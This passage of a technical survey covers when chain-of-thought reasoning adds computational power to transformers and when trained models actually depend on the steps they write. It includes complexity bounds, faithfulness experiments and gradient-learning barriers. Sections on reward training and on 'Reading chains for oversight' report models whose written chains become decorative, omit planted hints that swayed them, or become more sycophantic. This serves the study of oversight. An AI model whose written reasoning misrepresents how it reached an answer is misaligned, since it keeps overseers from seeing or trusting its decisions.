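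All these proofs use hand-chosen weights, so they show that a transformer can express a function, but not that a prompt will get a model to write the chain of thought or that training will produce the weights.

### How short can a chain be?

The simulation implies some lower limits on chain length. A transformer with a linear chain cannot solve any problem that needs much more than n² time. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems can be solved in n³ time but not in n², so they need longer chains whatever the weights are. For the five objects, a logarithmic chain is too short if TC0 and NC1 differ, though the argument doesn't prove that the chain needs a token for every move.

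*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Bavandpour et al., 2025) proves sharper limits for a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. Such a transformer needs a chain of length proportional to n to compute the parity of n bits. The proof fixes some of the input bits so that the heads keep attending to them. Each written token then depends on only a few of the remaining bits, so a short chain leaves some bit with no influence on the answer. Since parity depends on every bit, the answer must be wrong for some inputs.

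Tomlinson and colleagues (2026) instead study a model in which only a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of attended tokens can pass from one part of the prompt to the rest. They prove that the number of reasoning tokens needed to decide whether most of n bits are ones then grows at least in proportion to n, and that the same is true of deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph.

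These limits depend heavily on the type of attention. A transformer that averages over all positions with logarithmic precision can compute the fraction of ones in a single pass, so it can decide majority without a chain of thought. Parity is also possible in one pass, since it is in TC0. A minimum chain length proved for one idealized transformer is weak evidence of how many tokens a commercial model has to write.

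### Filler tokens and extra layers

A model can also get more computation without writing intermediate results. One way is padding, in which the user or the model adds meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, before the answer. Each dot gives the transformer another position at which to calculate. For example, checking whether any three of 100 numbers add up to zero involves 161,700 triples, and with enough dots each triple can have its own position.

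But the dots are the same for every input, so they carry no result from the top layer back to the bottom. Padding lets the transformer do more operations in parallel without lengthening the sequence of operations. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that a transformer of fixed depth and width, given a polynomial number of padding tokens, can solve every problem in TC0 and no others. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, padding does not help with the five objects.

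If the number of layers grows with log n, a transformer can carry out the tree of pairs, with one round per layer. For 1,024 moves, this takes ten rounds, compared with 1,024 tokens in the written chain. The extra layers do not need their own weights, because the network can run the same block of layers repeatedly, which is called looping.

Looping also has a limit. Merrill and Sabharwal show that padded transformers whose number of loops grows as a power of log n solve the problems in NC, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a depth that grows as a power of log n. Most theorists believe that NC is smaller than P. If so, some problems in P need a much longer sequence of steps, which a chain of thought of polynomial length can provide.

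### Is TC0 really smaller than NC1?

The argument about the five objects depends on TC0 and NC1 being different, which nobody appears to have proved. In August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta described even the weaker question of whether TC0 equals P as open. A proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would have settled that question, since NC1 lies inside P.

AI systems have since solved many problems in complexity theory, but they do not seem to have settled whether TC0 and NC1 are different. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 families of results in theoretical computer science from October, and none is about TC0 and NC1. The closest result concerns circuits of depth three. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) strengthens that line of work, but for AC0, whose circuits have no threshold gates.

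In November, OpenAI and Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. After reviewing that week's results in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long. Fortnow still doubts this. He notes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that such a proof would have to show, among other things, that every possible set of neural network weights fails on a problem like finding large groups of mutual friends. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not separate TC0 from NC1.

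Most theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to differ, but they could be wrong. If the two classes are equal, wide enough transformers could find the final order of the five objects in one pass. Polynomial-length chains of thought would still add power unless TC0 also equals P.

Some benefits of chains of thought have been proved without relying on unproved assumptions. Unlimited chains extend what transformers can compute, because a program can simulate one pass of a logarithmic-precision transformer using only a logarithmic amount of memory, and some computable problems provably need more. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-layer Transformer*, proved a more concrete result for decoders, transformers in which each position reads only itself and earlier positions. Without a chain of thought, a decoder with L layers needs vectors whose dimension grows as a power of the input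 length n to apply in sequence L functions given in its input, but with one it does not need such large vectors.

### Precision and unlimited length

The TC0 bound also depends on how many bits each number has. With unlimited precision, a single number could store the whole input, and the proof would fail because the lookup tables in the simulation would become exponentially large. If each number has only a constant number of bits, one pass can solve only problems in AC0. It follows, without any unproved assumption, that no such transformer computes parity at every length.

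Actual models use a constant number of bits per number, often 16. Sixteen bits can represent at most 65,536 values, too few for one number to count a million tokens exactly. On short inputs, 16 bits is more than log₂ n, so logarithmic precision may describe the model better.

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) object that most earlier constructions of Turing-complete transformers use a separate transformer for each limit on input length. They prove that a single transformer with fixed finite precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, even with a chain of thought, because its position encodings eventually repeat and small attention weights get rounded to zero.

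Another setting allows infinite precision but requires the chosen token to beat every other token's score by a fixed margin. Changing one token in an input of length n changes the final vector of an L-layer transformer by at most C(ln n)^(L−1)/n, where C depends on the network. Two sums that differ in one digit must at some point lead to different next tokens, and until then the two texts differ only in that digit, so the margin must shrink towards zero as n grows. Greedy decoding can still pick a token that leads by 0.0001, but sampling between two tokens with that lead picks each about half the time.

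The objection holds for inputs of unlimited length but matters little at ordinary lengths. With two layers, the bound falls to about 0.007C at 1,000 tokens. But with 12 layers, (ln n)¹¹/n is about 3.5 million at a million tokens and doesn't fall below 1 until roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ tokens. The transformer that Qiao and colleagues define also has no layer normalization, which Merrill and Sabharwal rely on to recover small differences. Qiao and colleagues restore Turing completeness by giving finite-precision transformers an external memory and simple tools, which is closer to how people use AI agents.

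### What a finite network can do anyway

Every real model has a maximum input length, and the circuit bounds alone don't rule out any computation at a fixed length. A 12-layer transformer can in principle find the final order of five objects after 4,096 moves in a single pass. Each position stores the product of two moves after the first layer, four after the second, and 2¹² = 4,096 after the twelfth. In each layer, attention fetches one earlier product, and the feed-forward network combines it with the position's own product using a table of 14,400 entries, which current models are easily large enough to hold.

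Larger tables shorten the written chain further. A table that takes the current order and the next two moves has 120³, or 1,728,000, entries and halves the chain's length. Taking three moves at a time requires about 207 million entries, and taking four requires about 25 billion. Memorization is therefore a practical way to replace a few steps, but each further move multiplies the number of entries by 120.

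The theorems describe how the required depth or chain length grows with input length, but they do not give the input length at which a particular model must fail. If a 12-layer model gets lists of 50 moves wrong without a chain of thought, the circuit bound is not the reason, because a 12-layer model with suitable weights could handle lists of about 4,000 moves.

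## When models depend on the steps they write

A chain of thought extends what a model computes only if the answer depends on it. If the network could have found the answer in one pass, the answer may not depend on the chain, even when both are correct.

### Necessity, causal use and sufficiency

A chain is *necessary* for a task if the network cannot do the task in one pass, whatever its weights. A model makes *causal use* of its chain if altering the chain or cutting it short changes the answer. A chain is *sufficient* if a reader can recover the answer from the chain alone.

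The four moves in the earlier example gave the orders BACDE, EBACD, ABECD and ABEDC. This list is a sufficient chain but an unnecessary one, since a model can easily compute four moves in one pass. To find out whether the model uses the list, an experimenter can change the second entry to EBADC and let the model continue with the last two moves, which swap places 1 and 3 and then places 4 and 5. The model will answer ABECD if it works from its latest entry, but still ABEDC if it got its answer straight from the question.

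Suppose a model numbers the 120 possible orders in some arbitrary way and writes 17, 93, 4, 58. Its answer may depend entirely on these numbers, but a reader who doesn't know the numbering learns nothing from them. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that real chains can work like this, because the readable meaning of a token may have little to do with its role in the computation. A transcript alone also can't show whether the answer depends on the written steps. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which calls this property "necessity", points out that testing for it requires changing the chain and seeing what happens to the answer.

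### Problems with more steps

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three models on the same problems with and without a chain of thought. The models had to answer within 32 or 64 tokens (256 for code) without a chain of thought, and had 2,048 tokens with one. The table shows how many percentage points the chain of thought added to accuracy.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
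|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge, multiple choice) | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

The benefit of a chain of thought also grew with the number of calculations in a problem. Writing a chain raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 54% to 98% on GSM8K problems with one calculation, from 18% to 92% on those with four to six, and from 7% to 93% on those with seven or more, though only 14 problems were that long. Memorization probably doesn't explain the gain, because the chain still added 60 to 65 points on problems with new names and numbers.

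The experiment measures how much serial work these particular models have learned to do without writing out the steps. It doesn't show that the chains were strictly necessary, because seven calculations are few for a network with 64 layers, and the theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu that inspired the study applies to these models only at prompt lengths that are physically impossible. It also can't separate the benefit of recording intermediate results from the benefit of more computation, since a transformer gets both by writing tokens.

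On HumanEval, explaining first instead of writing code directly hurt only the smallest model, whose score dropped 28.7 points. The drop remains unexplained.

### Taking the chain away

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) study more directly whether a model needs the steps it writes. In *Ceiling of a Task*, they define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that TC0 circuits can reach on random inputs. If an experimenter replaces the model's chain with filler that doesn't depend on what the model wrote, the answer comes from the question and the filler in a single pass. A TC0 circuit can simulate that pass, so accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained.

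The main test is a version of the five-object problem that allows only the 60 rearrangements an even number of swaps can produce. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer without a chain can do essentially no better on long lists than guessing, which is right 1 time in 60, or 1.67%. Small transformers trained with a chain of running products solved every list of up to 128 moves. With the chain erased, they scored between 1.48% and 1.88%. Models that had also gone through reinforcement learning on the final answer scored 71% to 80% on lists of 32 moves with their chains and 1.4% to 1.9% without them.

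Such a collapse doesn't prove that a task requires written steps, because the same thing happened with addition modulo 60, which a transformer can do in one pass. The models trained with chains had learned to depend on them and fell to chance when the chains were removed, while models trained without chains did the addition correctly.

Networks trained without a chain, but with the correct running product as the target at every position, could follow about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. More layers evidently help, up to a point. Skipping steps in the chain is possible in principle, but models that wrote only some of the running products stayed at chance in every setting tried.

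He and colleagues also gave Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters a verbal version of the five-object problem. With four moves, the largest model answered correctly 62% of the time with a chain of thought, and no model exceeded 3% without one. Because the problem has so few moves, this again reflects what the models learned in training.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of four reasoning models by 52 to 60 points. On AIME 2024, it lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 points. Nobody knows the ceilings of these benchmarks, but the models clearly used their chains. Some of that use was simple copying. With only the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B answered 33% of the AIME 2024 problems correctly, and that half already contained the answer for 38% of them. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, presumably because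 the model could still find the sentence containing the answer.

### Changing one step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step in a correct chain, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The type of error doesn't explain the difference, because changing a number or operation, as was done on GSM8K, led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard.

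Jia and Mu conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks. This is hard to reconcile with Kurtulush's results, in which GSM8K was one of the benchmarks where chains helped most. The likely reason is that Gemma kept writing after the corrupted step and could redo the calculation in later steps. A model can therefore recover from one wrong step and still need a chain. Errors spread less often in a model that had learned from reasoning chains through distillation from DeepSeek-R1. This may also be because it checked its steps better, rather than because it used the chain less.

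Other experiments look for the answer inside the network. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS from their internal activations partway through a chain. On MMLU questions, the probe could often predict the answer near the start, well before another model reading the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probe and the text-reading model improved at more similar rates. Stopping the chain once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

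The model may still change an answer that a probe can read early. A probe can confuse signals about the final answer with signals about what the model is about to write, and *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates the two. Still, the tokens saved on MMLU are good evidence that much of the text there contributed little to the answer.

### Accuracy without useful chains: the ReasoningGym study

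A reward that depends only on the final answer does not require the model to use its chain of thought. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested how RLVR affects chains of thought on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can check. They mainly used Qwen2.5-3B, training it separately on each task with GRPO and 20,000 examples.

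Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the chain after each token and forces an answer. Let p_k be the probability of the model's original answer after the first k tokens of the chain, and p_T its probability after all T tokens. Then

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two biased coins that land heads with these probabilities. It is 0 if the coins are the same and, with logarithms to base 2, at most 1. For example, suppose the probability of the answer after each token of a four-token chain is 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 1. The divergence between 0.25 and 1 is about 0.55, so CIR is 3 × 0.55 / 4, or 0.41. If the probability is 1 from the start, CIR is 0.

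The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), uses another language model. The experimenters delete the answer from the chain and have this model work it out from what remains, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with steps missing.

CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. SR fell on 17. Both fell on matrix manipulation, for example, where the model applies a list of operations to a grid of numbers. Accuracy improved, but the chains shrank to vague plans that never showed the intermediate grids. On a small sudoku, the model only restated the rules before answering. A Llama model trained on a puzzle called Futoshiki ended up with chains that were just the phrase "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions.

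To test whether these chains had any effect, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained additional models to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models with chains were on average 5 points less accurate than the direct ones. Where at least one measure ended high, they were 18 points more accurate. So low scores on both measures did identify tasks on which RLVR had improved something other than the written reasoning.

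Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Below that threshold, SR fell on 63% of tasks. The boundary isn't sharp, since both measures also improved on the hardest MATH problems, where accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. A small model plausibly cannot improve that much on such problems without using its chain of thought.

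Even a sufficient chain can be wrong. In one of the study's examples from MATH, the task is to find the area of the region between y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|, which is a square of area 4.5. The trained model's chain describes a triangle with the wrong corners, but the triangle's area also happens to be 4.5, so a reader can still recover the right answer from the chain.

The study found two remedies. The first, tested on eight tasks with CIR and SR near 0, was to train the model before RLVR on chains written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. With 64 of these chains, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65 by the end of RLVR, and accuracy also ended higher. The second, which requires no expert chains, was to add CIR or SR to the outcome reward with equal weight. Rewarding either property generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. The extra reward did not reliably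 help on tasks where the model had almost never answered correctly.

All of these results come from models with at most 7 billion parameters. They may not hold for much larger models, since more tasks ended with high SR at 7 billion, though some still had CIR near 0.

### Objections to cutting chains short

CIR relies on truncating the chain. *LIFT* (2025) notes that truncation, unlike inserting errors, avoids the confusion that an unnatural or inconsistent step can cause. But a model that can answer without the rest of its chain may still have used it in the original run. CIR is also lower when a model checks its answer. If the model in the four-token example found the answer halfway and then verified it, so that the probabilities were 0.25, 0.25, 1 and 1, CIR would fall from 0.41 to 0.27, although the answer depended on the chain just as much.

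Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, raise a more serious problem. Cutting a chain removes information, so a high score may reflect the loss of a useful fact rather than reliance on the reasoning. When they inserted a sentence that revealed the answer, the score on a related truncation measure ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on its position.

The problem gets worse when CIR is used as a reward. When Gemma-3-4B was trained on two kinds of puzzle, adding CIR to the reward shortened the average chain from 1,890 tokens to 316. Accuracy on five unseen kinds of puzzle was 34.2%, compared with 41.8% with the outcome reward alone. The model could apparently raise its score by writing so little that its answer was close to a guess, which any cut to the chain can change. This result is a reason not to rely too much on the earlier finding that rewarding CIR does not harm accuracy.

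Their alternative shuffles the lines of the chain and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. Using this score as a reward raised accuracy on the unseen puzzles to 46.8%. But the score can miss cases where the chain causally affects the answer. Shuffling sentences barely affected the models tested by He and colleagues, although removing the whole chain cut their accuracy by more than half on some benchmarks. The score also comes from a frozen copy of the model from before training, so it does not directly test whether the trained model uses its chain.

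### Reading chains for oversight

Someone who oversees an AI system might read its chain of thought to find out how it reached a decision. This would be worthwhile if the model needed the chain to do the task, as it does when the task takes more sequential steps than one pass allows. The model then has to pass some intermediate results through the chain, where an overseer can look for them.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, try to measure how much computation a model can do without writing it down. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation that passes through no readable intermediate result. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, it is at most 11,662 basic operations. This upper bound leaves room for a lot of unwritten computation, but a model may be unable to use most of it.

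A model's opaque serial depth depends heavily on its architecture. If the model feeds unreadable vectors back into itself instead of tokens, the depth grows with every step. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that revises a whole draft up to 48 times. Its opaque serial depth is about 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if the drafts are readable, but roughly 48 times if they are not. It is hard to decide what counts as readable. Under the definition in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), tokens can still count as rooted in natural language after reinforcement learning, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that a heavily trained model's chain of thought still means what it appears to mean.

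A model needs written steps only for the long part of a computation. Copying a hint takes very few steps, so the model need not write them down even if the rest of the problem requires a chain. Yu, Chen and colleagues planted hints, such as a professor's supposed answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Before training, the chain acknowledged the hint in 20.2% of these cases. Training on outcomes alone raised accuracy on the unseen puzzles from 37.0% to 41.8%, but the acknowledgment rate fell to 18.8%. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning often made chains less faithful in models that process images and text. High accuracy alone is therefore not a reason to trust a chain as a record of how the model got its answer.

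Jia and Mu are pessimistic even about hard tasks, where the model does follow its chain, because an error can spread before a monitor intervenes. That seems too strong, since an overseer can often read the chain before anyone acts on the answer. But making models rely more on their chains can also make them more sycophantic. The shuffling reward raised acknowledgment of hints to 34.0%, but the model's score for giving in to hints rose to 0.218, compared with 0.139 after ordinary outcome training.

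## Why training can miss a function the network can express

Gradient training changes a network's weights a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the error on the current examples. It can find a function only if these small changes lead towards it. For some sets of functions that a network can express, the gradient is nearly the same whichever function in the set produced the labels, so it provides almost no information about which one to learn.

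### The gradient of a hidden parity

Suppose each input x consists of d random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label h_S(x) is the parity, or product, of the bits in a hidden subset S. There are 2^d possible subsets, including the empty one, whose parity is always +1.

Any two different parities are uncorrelated. For example, the parity of bits 1 and 3 times the parity of bits 3 and 4 equals the parity of bits 1 and 4, because bit 3 appears twice and its square is 1. That product is +1 for half of all inputs and −1 for the other half, so it averages 0. A guess that includes 49 of the 50 correct bits therefore agrees with the labels no more often than a coin flip would.

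Now let p(x) be the network's output and gⱼ(x) its derivative with respect to weight j. With the squared loss ½E[(p(x) − h_S(x))²], the gradient for weight j is

E[p(x) gⱼ(x)] − E[h_S(x) gⱼ(x)].

Only the second term depends on the hidden set. It is the correlation between gⱼ and the parity of that set. Because the parities are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, they behave like perpendicular axes, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

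Σ_S (E[h_S(x) gⱼ(x)])² = E[gⱼ(x)²].

With two bits, for instance, there are four inputs and four parities. If gⱼ is 1 on one input and 0 on the other three, its correlation with each parity is +¼ or −¼. The squares of the four correlations add up to ¼, which is also the average of gⱼ² over the four inputs.

The 2^d parities split this fixed total, so the average share is E[gⱼ²]/2^d. Summed over all the weights, the variance of the gradient across hidden sets is at most G²/2^d, where G² is the sum of the E[gⱼ²]. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves this bound and extends it to some common classification losses.

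With G = 1 and d = 20, the variance is at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the part of the gradient that depends on S is typically no longer than about 0.001. With d = 50, these limits fall to 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ and about 0.00000003. At any given setting of the weights, fewer than nine hidden sets in a million shift the 50-bit gradient by more than 0.00001.

A trainer also has to estimate the gradient from examples. Averaging over m examples leaves sampling noise of about G/√m, which falls to the size of the signal only when m is about 2^d. That is about a million examples for 20 bits and 10¹⁵ for 50 bits. A batch of ten million examples would still leave noise about 10,000 times larger than the 50-bit signal. A bigger network doesn't solve this, because a larger G increases the noise and the signal by the same factor.

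Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested the prediction on a network with one hidden layer of 10d units, which is wide enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as d increased, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than chance within a reasonable time. They stress that training fails because the gradient contains too little information about the target, not because it gets stuck in a bad local minimum.

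### Learning only from averages

Training takes many steps, so it can still succeed after one uninformative gradient. The statistical-query model can be used to analyze the whole run. In this model, the learner can query the average of some quantity over the data, but not individual examples, and each answer may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent on large batches fits this model because each gradient is an average that can only be estimated to limited accuracy.

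The bound for parity follows from the same sum of squares. With G = 1, at most 1/τ² hidden sets can shift the gradient by more than τ. For every other set, the part of the gradient that does not depend on the hidden set is an acceptable answer. A learner that keeps getting this answer rules out at most 1/τ² sets per step. With τ = 0.01, that is 10,000 sets, so it would take at least 105 steps to go through the parities on 20 bits and about 113 billion for those on 50.

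Here the errors in the answers are as unhelpful as possible. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove a similar limit for ordinary random noise. They measure how similar the functions in a class are by drawing two at random, squaring their correlation and taking the average, which they call cross-predictability (CP). If gradient descent uses batches of m fresh examples and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each update, its accuracy on evenly split yes-or-no labels is at most

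½ + (J/σ) (1/m + CP)^(1/4).

J is the total length of the updates that the same network would make if the labels were random. If the network, the number of steps and the other settings grow only polynomially, J/σ also grows only polynomially. For random parities, CP is 2^(−d), so the accuracy stays close to 50% if the batches are large enough.

Abbe and Sandon show that, for large enough d, noisy gradient descent on the full distribution fails to learn parities on d bits even with up to 2^(d/10) steps. That is about 10³⁰ steps at 1,000 bits, but only 32 at 50 bits. The theorem is therefore good evidence about how the difficulty grows with d, but little evidence about a particular 50-bit run. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives another version of the result for algorithms that receive slightly inaccurate gradients of a loss on a finite sample.

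Ordinary training uses small batches, whose gradients may carry more information than an average over all the data. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows when this matters. Let b be the batch size and ρ the precision to which the gradient is rounded. If bρ² is large enough, rounding hides the difference between the batch and the full distribution, and training is no more powerful than statistical queries. If bρ is small enough, the contributions of individual examples remain visible, and gradient training can in principle simulate any algorithm that learns from samples. One such algorithm is Gaussian elimination, which uses each example's exact label and so avoids the statistical-query limit.

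### Why a few hidden bits are easier

If the learner knows that the hidden set contains exactly k bits, there are far fewer candidates. For 50-bit inputs and G = 1, the same calculation gives these values:

| Hidden bits | Possible sets | Typical length of the signal, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 0.007 |
| 10 | about 10 billion | 0.00001 |
| 25 | about 126 trillion | 0.00000009 |

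With three hidden bits, about 20,000 examples reduce the sampling noise to the size of the signal. For a fixed k, the number of sets grows only polynomially, as d^k. Abbe and Sandon conclude that full gradient descent with polynomial resources can learn random k-bit parities if and only if k stays constant as d grows.

Training can be slow even with a polynomial bound, and its speed depends on the network. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares transformers with networks without attention on noisy parities of k bits. It suggests that attention lets a transformer find the relevant bits quickly, but only while the gradient's signal is strong enough relative to its noise, and that more varied data weaken the signal. This is still a hypothesis, since the experiments didn't measure the gradients directly.

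These calculations all assume that the learner doesn't know which bits count. If every bit always counts, there is only one possible function and nothing to average over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a suitable recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, can learn this full parity. The transformers of Tsilivis and colleagues failed on the full parity of 50-bit rows, so these calculations don't explain their failure. One possible explanation is how transformers combine their inputs.

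### Sensitive functions have sharp minima

The average sensitivity of a function is the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For three bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 3, since flipping any bit changes the answer. Majority has an average sensitivity of 1.5. Six of the eight inputs are split two to one, and flipping either of the two matching bits changes the answer. In the other two inputs all three bits match, so no single flip changes it. For n bits, the average sensitivity of parity is n, and that of majority is roughly 0.8√n. If a function depends on only k fixed bits, its average sensitivity is at most k.

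Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, show that high sensitivity makes a transformer fragile. Attention averages over positions, so flipping one bit among n usually changes the result by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the transformer has to amplify this difference enough to reverse the answer, which it can do with large weights or layer normalization.

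Their first theorem bounds how much amplification is needed. Let s be the average sensitivity, H the number of attention heads, B the total stretching from layer normalization, and C a number that depends on the size of the weights. Then

C · E[B²] ≥ s/√(n log n) − H/n.

For parity, the main term on the right is about 4.7 at 100 bits and 33 at 10,000 bits. For majority, it is below 0.4 at both lengths. So a transformer that computes parity needs larger weights or more stretching as inputs get longer, while one that computes majority does not.

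Amplification also magnifies small errors in the weights. The second theorem gives a lower bound on the average squared change in the output when all the weights move a small distance ρ in a random direction. For a function with answers of ±1 and long enough inputs, this change is at least s/n minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the width of the network. This holds however small ρ is, though a smaller ρ may require longer inputs. For parity, s/n is 1, the same change as if every output changed from ±1 to 0. The weights that compute parity therefore lie at a very narrow minimum of the loss. For majority, s/n approaches 0 as inputs get longer, so the theorem does not imply a narrow minimum.

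In experiments on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the minima for parity became sharper as the length increased. The minima for majority and two other functions less sensitive than parity were far flatter and changed little. With 25-bit parity, the loss fell suddenly just as the sharpness rose. When transformers learned random functions from part of the input table, they filled in the rest with a less sensitive function than the true one.

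Writing out the steps removes the problem because each new running parity depends on only two values. Each step therefore has a sensitivity of 2 regardless of n, and Hahn and Rofin found little sharpness even at around 300 bits. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* shows that sensitivity also grows in proportion to n for multiplication, finding a median, and deciding whether a path connects two points.

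A narrow minimum is hard to hit, but the theorem does not prove that training misses it, because the theorem describes the shape of the loss and not the path that training takes. It also applies only to very long inputs and to transformers in which every position reads every other. Some training runs did reach the minimum for 25 bits. The analysis averaged 39 of these runs and excluded runs that failed. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) builds on this work and links functions that combine more bits to larger weights and greater curvature.

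A smooth-looking loss landscape can also be hard to descend. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs in pairs, like a knockout tournament. For full parity, these networks have no local minima that block learning. A network that has half learned the function has a downhill path, but any such path has order at least n/2, so the loss is almost flat at first and the gradient gives little indication of which way to go.

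*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) notes that some hand-built transformers for parity use design choices that standard gradient methods cannot train.

### The globality barrier

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use the *globality degree* to measure how many input tokens a learner must look at together to learn anything useful about the answer. It is the smallest number of tokens that, combined with a count of how often each token occurs in the input, give at least an inverse-polynomial amount of information about the label. For the parity of a hidden set of k bits in an n-bit input, with k at most n/2, the degree is k, because any k − 1 bits leave both answers equally likely.

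The main example is a graph with 2n points and 2n edges. The edges form either one big cycle or two separate cycles of length n, and the model has to decide whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for n = 7 or more within 100,000 training steps, each on 512 new examples. The model probably had enough depth, since following seven edges takes only three rounds of doubling the distance.

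They conjecture that an ordinary transformer, starting from random weights, can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. They call the "only if" part the globality barrier. They prove it only for one version of the task, in which the points form either one cycle or three, when training uses gradient descent on the full distribution with limited precision or added noise.

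A model that has only found a shortcut can appear to have overcome the barrier. On random graphs with 24 points and 24 edges, a transformer reached about 80% accuracy at deciding whether one point led to another. A rule that answers "not connected" when the first point has no outgoing edge or the second has no incoming edge would have scored about 82%. On graphs made of cycles, where this rule is useless, the model was right half the time.

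Intermediate steps can overcome the barrier, but it matters what the model learns about them. The term *scratchpad* here means a chain of thought.

| Scratchpad | What training provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | Extra tokens, but no targets for them | The barrier remains |
| Educated | Correct intermediate steps | Overcomes the barrier if each step needs few tokens |
| Inductive | Correct steps, each computed from only the question and the latest state | Also overcomes the barrier, and works better on longer problems |

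Parity has a globality degree of 2 when the scratchpad steps are running products, and the cycle task has a degree of 3 when they are the steps of a search. Transformers learned both tasks with these scratchpads. But a model trained on educated scratchpads with 6-step searches failed on 12-step searches. The inductive scratchpad fixed this by hiding all but the latest state. With this scratchpad, models trained on parity with up to 30 bits worked on inputs of up to 50 or 55 bits.

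The negative result for agnostic scratchpads assumes random initial weights, but reinforcement learning of language models starts from a model already trained on many written steps. The result therefore doesn't rule out learning from a reward for the final answer, even though the steps have no targets there either.

Globality and sensitivity lead to opposite predictions for full parity. The number of ones alone determines the answer, so Abbe and colleagues expect that some ordinary transformer can learn it. Its first layer could average the n bits, and later layers could memorize the answer for each of the n + 1 possible averages. Hahn and Rofin would reply that neighbouring averages get closer as n grows, so this solution becomes more fragile. Both can be right at moderate lengths, where a solution may be hard to find but still learnable with a suitable set-up.

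### Networks built to be trainable

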